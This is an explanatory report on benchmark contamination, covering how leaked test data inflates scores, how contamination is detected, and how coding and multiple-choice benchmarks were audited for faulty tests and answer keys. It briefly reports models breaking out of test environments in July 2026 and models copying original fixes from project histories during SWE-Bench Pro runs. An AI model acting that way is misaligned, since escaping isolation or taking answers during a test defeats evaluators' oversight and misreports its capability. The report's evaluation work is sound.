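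*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by whether the information reaches the model in training or during the test, and subdivides the training cases by what the information is about. For each of the five resulting types, at least one common remedy fails.

| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy that works | Remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
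| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | Keeping the test private | Filtering only word-for-word copies out of the training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the question | Questions whose answer no single document contains | Keeping the test private |
| Temporal | The later outcome that settles the question | Questions still open when the training data end | Checking the source documents, which predate the outcome |
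| Distributional | The general pattern of such questions | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, and comparing the scores | Writing new questions on an old template |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test run | Clearing the test environment, cutting off the network and reading the logs | Every remedy applied to training data |

Suppose a hospital writes a private test of clinical genetics in which each question describes a patient and asks which gene caused the disease. Nobody outside the hospital has the questions, so there is no direct contamination. But the hospital wrote them from published case reports, which the model's developer probably collected from the web for training. This derivative contamination would let the model match the patient to a report instead of reasoning from the symptoms.

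Although the hospital kept its test private, the test could still be contaminated in three ways. Some questions ask the model to predict a gene from the evidence available in 2020. If researchers identified the gene in 2023 and the training data run to 2025, the model can recall the discovery instead of predicting it, which is temporal contamination. Contamination is distributional if the questions follow a standard exam format so closely that the model can answer from the format. Finally, if the model can search the web during the test, it may find the answer in the case report.

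Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. By this rule, a paraphrased or translated question is still direct contamination, although a filter for identical text will miss it. They cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. Distributional contamination doesn't require a copy of any question. Similarly, training on data from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, can raise a model's ranking on that site.

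Acquired contamination depends on the individual run. In a coding test, for example, the project's version history may contain the fix that the model has to write. The maker of a benchmark cannot rule this out for everyone who uses it, so whoever runs the test has to check. Angulo and colleagues do not count telling a model not to look for answers as a control, because the result would then depend on the model complying. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models under evaluation broke out of their test environment. None of the 38 published documents that Angulo and colleagues audited addressed all five types of contamination.

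Even direct contamination is hard to prevent on a hosted model, because anyone who tests the model sends the questions to the vendor. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that evaluations of closed models through their web interfaces exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets.

### What leaked questions add to a score

Let s be the share of questions that leaked, L the model's accuracy on them, and C its accuracy on clean questions. The reported score is a mixture:

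score = s × L + (1 − s) × C

If 20% of the questions leaked and the model answers 95% of those correctly, but only 70% of the clean ones, its score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. Leakage inflates the score by s × (L − C), where s is the share of questions that leaked and L and C are the model's accuracy on leaked and clean questions. Here that is 5 points. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 78%, which excludes the model's 70% accuracy on clean questions.

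Leakage can also reverse a ranking if it affects models unequally.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean questions | 70% | 73% |
| Share of questions leaked | 20% | 5% |
| Accuracy on leaked questions | 95% | 95% |
| Reported score | 75.0% | 74.1% |

Model B is 3 points better than Model A but ranks below it. If 20% of the questions had leaked to both models, B would have scored 77.4% and led A by less than 3 points.

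An evaluator who knew which questions had leaked could leave them out. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) object in *When Benchmarks Leak* that this changes the test and becomes unreliable when leakage is moderate or severe. The remaining questions may be few, and they may be easier or harder than the original set.

### Experiments that leak the answers on purpose

The gap between L and C is hard to measure in existing models, because the leaked questions may also be easier or more familiar. Singh (2026) avoided this problem in *LeakScale* by choosing which questions to leak. The experiment uses 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task has one missing value, which the model picks from four options. The correct option is arbitrary and appears only in a private list, so the model cannot find it by reasoning.

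For each programming language and each of two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights). One adapter was trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and the other on the answers to the rest. Singh could then compare results on the same task with and without exposure to its answer, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
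|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | 2.78 to 3.66 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | 5.71 to 8.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | 9.85 to 11.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | 2.97 to 5.56 |

This is good evidence that exposure alone can raise a score, but the figures cannot be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. Accuracy without exposure is at the 25% chance level by design here, whereas on an ordinary benchmark a model can also solve questions by reasoning. The size of the effect also depends on the training. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, and the models still chose correctly only 28% to 36% of the time, so a question can be in the training data many times without the model answering it reliably.

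*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a larger effect on ordinary benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 averaged 42.5% on six of them after further training on 15,000 clean examples. When it was trained instead on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%, 10.8 points higher. The score on one of the six, a mathematics contest, did not change. With 1.2 million clean examples, the model averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of ordinary training data helped more than the leaked answers did.

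The effect of contamination also varies with model size and the stage of training. Angulo and colleagues cite a finding that contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) reports that leakage early in training raises scores temporarily, while late leakage has a larger final effect. It also describes cases where training and test data overlap but scores do not rise.

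### Searching for copies of the test

A customer usually wants to know whether a particular model has seen a particular test. The available methods differ in what they require, and several do not work on a hosted model.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | Can an outsider use it on a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | The training data | Paraphrases and translations | No, but anyone can search the web for copies |
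| Marker string | A unique string in the test files | Copies without the string | Yes, but only a positive result means much |
| Completing test items | The model's replies | Items the model met but does not reproduce | In part |
| Likelihood test | The probabilities of words in the text | The difference between a test and similar text | Rarely |
| Rewritten items | New wording of equal difficulty | Gains that survive rewording | Yes |
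| Twin test | Many new questions of equal difficulty | Familiarity with the general pattern | Yes |
| Split by date | Dated questions and a known training cutoff | Changes in difficulty over time | Yes |

A text-overlap search looks for word sequences that appear in both the test and the training data. Developers can run one before training and remove the matches. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's search for GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. A match does not show that the overlap raised the model's score, and the search may miss paraphrased questions.

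Outsiders do not have the training data, but they can check whether a test is on the web. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of its 57 subjects, in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results and the correct answer did too. By this test, 13.8% of the questions were flagged. The rates for single subjects are very uncertain because each is based on only nine questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7% (six of nine), with a Wilson interval from 35% to 88%.

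Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4. The result would therefore be the same whether or not any model had benefited from contamination.

A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's maker puts in its files. Developers can use it to find those files and exclude them from training data. An outsider can prompt a hosted model with the first half of the string and see whether the model supplies the rest. A correct completion is strong evidence that a marked file was in the training data. A failure is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, since people often copy them to other websites without the marker, and a model may not reproduce a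 string that appeared only once or twice in its training data. A marker in the answer key can also help show that a model obtained the answers during a test, because the marker may appear in the logs of the run.

### Asking the model to complete the test

The clearest recent evidence of leakage comes from base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they also reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble".

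Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. By this measure, 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K had leaked into Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1%, zero and 0.8%. Age alone does not predict leakage, since TriviaQA, one of Bedrock's built-in datasets, has been public since 2017, yet none of the four models wrote out more than 0.3% of it.

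Matches can also occur without leakage. All four models appeared to have seen 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has one sentence can write the other.

To see how much the leaks could matter, Qin and colleagues recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
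|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, while Hy3 and DeepSeek lose less than two points. But the adjustment is severe, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked question without having seen it. It would give Model A in the earlier example a score of 56%, although its accuracy on clean questions is 70%.

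ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Those 17.2 points came from the 19.9% of questions with no detected leak, so the model solved about 86% of these, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the remaining questions were clean and equally hard, the mixture formula gives an inflation of about 5 points, rather than the full 74-point drop. The true figure may be higher, since some of the remaining questions could also have leaked without the model writing them out. ERNIE's proper place in the ranking is therefore uncertain.

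This method works best on models that people can download. A chat model tends to answer the question and stop, so Qin and colleagues switched off the signals that end a reply, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot do. If the vendor shows a coding agent's reasoning, evaluators can also check whether the agent states rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 9 of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and its predecessor in 1 of 63. One task asked for a four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, the newer model gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. OpenAI has also probed models for leaked solutions to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

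An outsider can test any hosted model by hiding part of a question and asking for the missing text. Reddy and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a word from the question, and flagged an MMLU question if the model supplied the word or at least half of the wrong option. On average, the six models they tested triggered the flag on 72.5% of the questions. This probably overstates memorization by a wide margin, because the researchers compare the results with random guessing. A good language model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and wrong options often follow a pattern. A fairer comparison would use new questions of the same kind, which no model could have memorized.

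DeepSeek-R1 never supplied a hidden word or option exactly, and in a related test it answered only 29% of the original four-option questions correctly, far below the other five models. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual form of memorization, but a technical fault in reading the model's replies is more likely.

### Likelihood tests and their reliability

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data. High probability alone is weak evidence that a model has seen a test, because simple or conventional text also gets it. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how the probability of a test item changes when another item from the same dataset is placed before it. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra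 item usually raises the probability by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorized the dataset, the extra item adds little and may interfere with recall. The contamination score is the share of items whose probability falls.

Zawalski and colleagues tested the method, called CoDeC, on models with known training data. It separated datasets in the training data from later, unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would give 50%.

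Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) got much worse results in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, which tested CoDeC and two other statistical methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. Part of the reason is that the task was harder. Many benchmarks have a training part, which developers may legitimately use, and a test part, which they should not, and the methods had to tell the two apart. CoDeC gave similar scores to both. On four collections of text from a known training set, it flagged both the parts the models had trained on and the parts the developers had held back. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since training on closely related text can also produce one.

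The other two methods failed for different reasons. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect text with similar text that the model was certainly not trained on. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on the four collections, where a well-matched comparison was available. But on the language model OLMo 2, it wrongly flagged the training parts of MMLU and DROP, perhaps because they differ from the test parts in style or difficulty. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a second model to write the comparison text. With 2,000 documents per collection, it was right in only 12 of 32 cases. This rose to 23 when the second model had far more text to learn from than most benchmarks contain.

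All three methods need token probabilities, which vendors of hosted models increasingly withhold. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts CoDeC to need only the model's output. It checks whether adding similar text changes the next word the model produces, at 16 places in each of 100 texts, with two requests per place and 3,200 in total. The method reached an AUC of 0.95 on 11 open models but gave no usable result on five hosted ones. Two Claude models mostly replied conversationally instead of continuing the text, and one Kimi and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between texts they had probably seen and recent ones. The method also requires the user to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some vendors no longer allow on newer models.

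A negative result may simply mean that the test was too small. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) give a formula for the smallest leaked share that a detector is likely to find:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions and e is the detector's strength. Strength is the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for unseen ones. The constant is the sum of 1.645, for a 5% rate of false alarms, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. A detector with a strength of 0.5 would need about 620 questions to detect the 20% leak in the earlier example. With 100 questions, it would probably detect a leak only if at least about half of them had leaked.

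Even this formula is a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that its sample sizes missed their target in all nine of the settings that passed their validity checks, and they recommend simulating the planned test instead. Estimating the strength also requires some questions that the model is known to have seen and others that it is known not to have seen, and an outsider rarely has these for a hosted model. Likelihood tests also have trouble with paraphrases, and no detector can certify that a benchmark will stay clean, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. For a hosted model, the accurate entry under direct contamination is often "unknown", which Angulo and colleagues accept as a valid answer in their disclosure form.

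### Rewritten questions

An outsider can also check for contamination by rewriting the questions and testing the model again. If the model relied on the original wording, its score should fall. Reddy and Karmakar did this with 100 MMLU questions and six models. The average score fell by 5.1 points when they paraphrased the questions and by 7.0 points when they reworded them to refer to their subjects indirectly.

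Results varied widely between models. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6 on those and 8.9 on the paraphrases. If a quarter of a model's answers change between right and wrong, the margin of error on its change in score is about 10 points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. GPT-4o also wrote the new versions, so they may have suited it better than the other models. Rewriting can also make a question harder or less clear, which would lower a model's score even if it had not been trained on the original.

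The same doubt applies to larger drops in coding tests. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 tasks and on modified versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Contamination would produce such drops, but so would harder tasks, and the experiment included no model known to be uncontaminated for comparison.

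A model whose score holds up when the tasks are rewritten may still have seen the test, because a model that has learned an answer can often use it when the wording changes. In LeakScale, exposure still had an effect of 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and of 2.8 to 5.6 points when the structure of the data or the program interface changed. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the set of changes before scoring and reporting the scores on both the original and changed tasks, with their margins of error.

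### Twin tests and splits by date

A twin test replaces the questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems modeled on GSM8K, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the problems without help from a language model, and other people solved them independently to check the answers. The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the estimated number of steps per problem and the size of the answers.

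Three checks tested whether the new problems matched the old ones in GSM8K. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication, which could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

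Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. (Al-Lawati and colleagues give the figure as 13%, but the current version of the GSM1k paper says 8%.) The drop appeared across most of the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k.

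The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have also seen the test. The mixture formula suggests another reason, which is that an easy test cannot show much inflation in a strong model. A model that solves 95% of clean questions can gain at most 5 points even if the whole test has leaked. The result does not carry over to harder benchmarks, where scores have more room to be inflated.

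*MMLU-CF* (2024) introduces a replacement for MMLU without such careful matching, with a private test set and a public set for practice. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the replacement and 88.0% on MMLU. The 14.6-point gap is much larger than any in the GSM1k study, but the new questions come from a broader range of sources, and the paper calls them challenging. Without a measure of how much harder they are, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to leakage.

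A twin test is expensive, and it stops working once its questions spread. To test hosted models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the vendors, so they held back a few extra problems in case it leaked. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that private tests are harder for others to verify, and that constantly updated ones make models hard to compare over time.

If a benchmark already contains dated questions, splitting it by date takes less work. The evaluator compares the model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench allows this comparison because it keeps adding new programming problems. Often there are too few recent questions for a reliable comparison. If a model solves 80 of 100 older problems and 26 of 40 newer ones, its accuracy drops by 15 points, but the margin of error is about 17 points.

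A significant drop may still have another cause, since newer problems may be harder. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which reformatting the questions alone created or removed a difference between scores on old and new questions. The cutoff date is also uncertain, because outsiders must rely on the developer for it, and later training can add more recent material. If the model can search the web during the test, even a question published that morning may already have an answer online.

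## Checking the tasks and answer keys for errors

A model that has never seen a test can still get the wrong score if the test is faulty. An answer key may list a wrong answer, or a program that checks code may reject a fix that works. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a good example because reviewers screened every task before its release and several groups have since audited it, with different results.

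### How SWE-bench grades a code fix

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a user's bug report or change request) that the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue without seeing the tests.

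Two sets of tests then grade the result. Those in the first set fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue. Those in the second pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the model's change broke anything else. The model solves the task only if its code passes every test in both sets.

This method may reject correct fixes because the developers wrote the first set of tests to confirm their own. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which a user reported that the software library scikit-learn ignored a setting called "copy". The developers decided to retire the setting and display a warning, and the test checks the exact wording of that warning. The user's report contains no hint of a warning, so a model has almost no chance of passing.

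In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove tasks with unclear issues or tests likely to reject valid solutions. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. Each reviewer rated the severity of both problems from 0 to 3. A task was removed if any reviewer rated either problem 2 or 3, or if it had another major problem. This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

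### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

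| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Overly broad tests, which check functions missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has overly strict tests. A user asked for pylint's diagrams to show the type of each variable. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If a model adds the types to the diagrams without creating a function of that name, its solution fails with an import error.

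A task from the mathematics library SymPy has overly broad tests. The developers fixed three issues with one function in a single change. The task describes only one of them, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure is the share of audited tasks that were faulty, though readers often take it as the share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that gave o3 trouble, where faults are more likely. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Few of those can have tests that reject nearly every correct fix, because o3 passed them consistently, but some may have tests that accept wrong fixes.

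An earlier audit by Brand and Denain (2025), *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, produced a lower figure, an estimated error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. For this Epoch AI report, they checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI's count is the better estimate because its engineers reviewed every task in a larger group, while Brand and Denain extrapolated from a small sample. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed".

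### What a score of 81% means

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks. The model with that score would then have solved about 97% of the 418 sound tasks, leaving only about 14 unsolved.

But models do solve some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If the top-scoring model also solved 31 faulty tasks, it solved only 373 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%. The best score rose 6 points over six months, which is 30 tasks, so solving faulty tasks could account for a gain of that size.

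A model can pass a test for an unstated detail by guessing it, inferring it from the surrounding code, or recalling it from training data. A model could plausibly guess a detail that follows the project's conventions, but not dozens of arbitrary names. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django. During the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter had perhaps been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django introduced it in version 4.1. The model apparently recalled this from Django's release notes, which is derivative contamination.

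OpenAI then looked for direct evidence of leakage in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave another model, GPT-5, the description, original fix and tests for each task, and had it question the three models for up to 15 turns. One model judge rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, which is strong evidence of leakage because nobody could work out the wording from the issue.

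The evidence from GPT-5.2 is weaker. GPT-5 had given it the hint that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could have worked out much of the fix from that. OpenAI's post gives examples but no count of affected tasks. It also reports no trial on tasks too new to be in the models' training data, which would have shown how often the method produces false positives. The probe therefore shows that parts of the benchmark leaked, but not how much the leak raised any score.

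### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

The reason was a second audit, which OpenAI describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had picked out, so neither would have caught faults it missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular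 AI coding test is broken* reports that in one task, from the OpenLibrary project, the description asks for a single space and the hidden test expects two.

Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. The best model had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3% of the benchmark, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound. In another 69, the main fault they found was that the tests checked too little, which makes a task easier. These two groups total 551 tasks, so at least 36 of the model's passes must have come on tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions.

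*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, reports that a leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, a difference of 114 tasks, or almost 16 points. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because models were copying fixes from the projects' histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later project history and blocks network access.

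*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is also Scale AI's response to the audits. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers checked the problems flagged by automated audits. Scale AI and its partner repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 tasks.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
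| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 affected tasks are 66% of the benchmark. About half of them had faults in the grading software or environment rather than in the task itself, so the 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%.

The engineers mostly repaired instructions and left the tests unchanged. To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix tried to solve the task from the new instructions. The repair counted only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than asking reviewers whether the instructions look clear, because it shows that someone can solve the task by following them.

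On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, all but four. The benchmark can still separate weaker models but can no longer rank the best ones. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking the network does not stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data.

An independent audit supports the finding that overly strict tests are common. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave each task's description and tests to two model judges from different companies. They counted a task as too strict only if both judges rated it as likely to fail some reasonable, correct fix. They flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in the original SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with a known status, the method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones, although most of the tasks in this check were clear cases.

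Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Counting all of these as correct would raise the scores of the 30 leading systems by up to 12 points. That figure is an upper limit because loosened tests also let wrong fixes through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed.

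Outsiders can't compare these flags with OpenAI's task by task. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either audit, so outsiders also can't recalculate a model's score without the faulty tasks.

### Errors that raise scores

Overly strict tests lower scores, while weak tests raise them. To find weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed, then added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted (2,184 of 11,041), and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses a text password, so it accepted 25 fixes that would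 fail if the password were stored as a number.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them. Newer benchmarks have weak tests too. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, but according to *Veritas* (2026), the reference fix still gets full marks with one piece removed in 36 of the 106 DeepSWE tasks examined.

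Human reviewers also reject many fixes that pass the tests. The research group METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. This rejection rate shows that a score on SWE-bench Verified overstates how often a project could use the model's work as it stands. It is not an error rate for the tests, because some objections were about style.

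METR found little sign of overly strict tests. Its maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. With so few issues, the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from about 1% to 18%. The maintainers judged whether they would accept a fix into the project, a higher standard than whether it works, so they probably rejected some working fixes. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests probably accept some fixes that don't work.

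### Wrong answers in a question benchmark

Auditing multiple-choice questions means checking the answer key. The best-known example is MMLU-Redux, a re-examination of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. They asked first whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether it was the one in the key. They traced questions to their original sources where they could.

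Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of the MMLU questions they checked. Adjusting for subject size, they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In Virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors. The key gave wrong answers to many fairly simple questions, perhaps because of mistakes in copying from a textbook. In one Formal Logic question, the key marks one formula as correct and another as wrong, although the two differ only in their brackets and mean the same thing.

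Removing the faulty questions changed some rankings, though the changes are smaller than they look. In Virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to a four-way tie for first, but only 43 sound questions were left, and the models just behind got one more question wrong. The second ranking also covered only ten models, far fewer than the first.

In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence of memorization, for the same reason that solving "impossible" coding tasks is suspicious. The argument is strong only when the key is wrong, because a model may choose the expected answer to an unclear question without having memorized it.

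Checking by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an AI auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of them, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. It flagged both the pylint and SymPy tasks without access to OpenAI's post. But on another coding benchmark, it found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. At least some of its reports are also false alarms, so it is more useful for choosing tasks for people to check than for measuring an error rate.

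### How to audit a benchmark

A buyer or researcher can repeat the main steps on any benchmark for which the individual answers are available:

1. Draw random samples from both the model's failures and its passes. Failures reveal wrong keys and overly strict tests, while passes reveal weak tests.
2. Give each item to at least three reviewers who work separately and don't know which model wrote the answer or how the benchmark scored it. Show them any automated verdict only after they have recorded their own.
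3. Ask for proof of each fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a good standard for code, which is that a test counts as too strict only if it rejects an actual alternative fix when someone runs it. For a question, the proof can be a reliable source for the right answer.
4. Record whether each fault raises or lowers the score.
5. If the reviewers checked every item, report each model's score with and without the faulty ones, using the same list for all models, and publish the list. If they checked only a sample, report a corrected estimate with its margin of error.

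Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. Reviewers check 50 of the 100 failures and find that 15 (30%) were right. They also check 50 of the 400 passes and find that 5 (10%) were wrong. The estimated number of correct answers is 0.9 × 400 + 0.3 × 100 = 390, or 78%.

The margin of error on this estimate is about 7 points. Most of it comes from the passes, because each pass in the sample represents eight tasks and each failure only two, so additional reviewing time should go to the passes first. If the reviewers had checked only the failures, they would have added 30 correct answers, subtracted none, and reported 86%.

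## Setting up a human review

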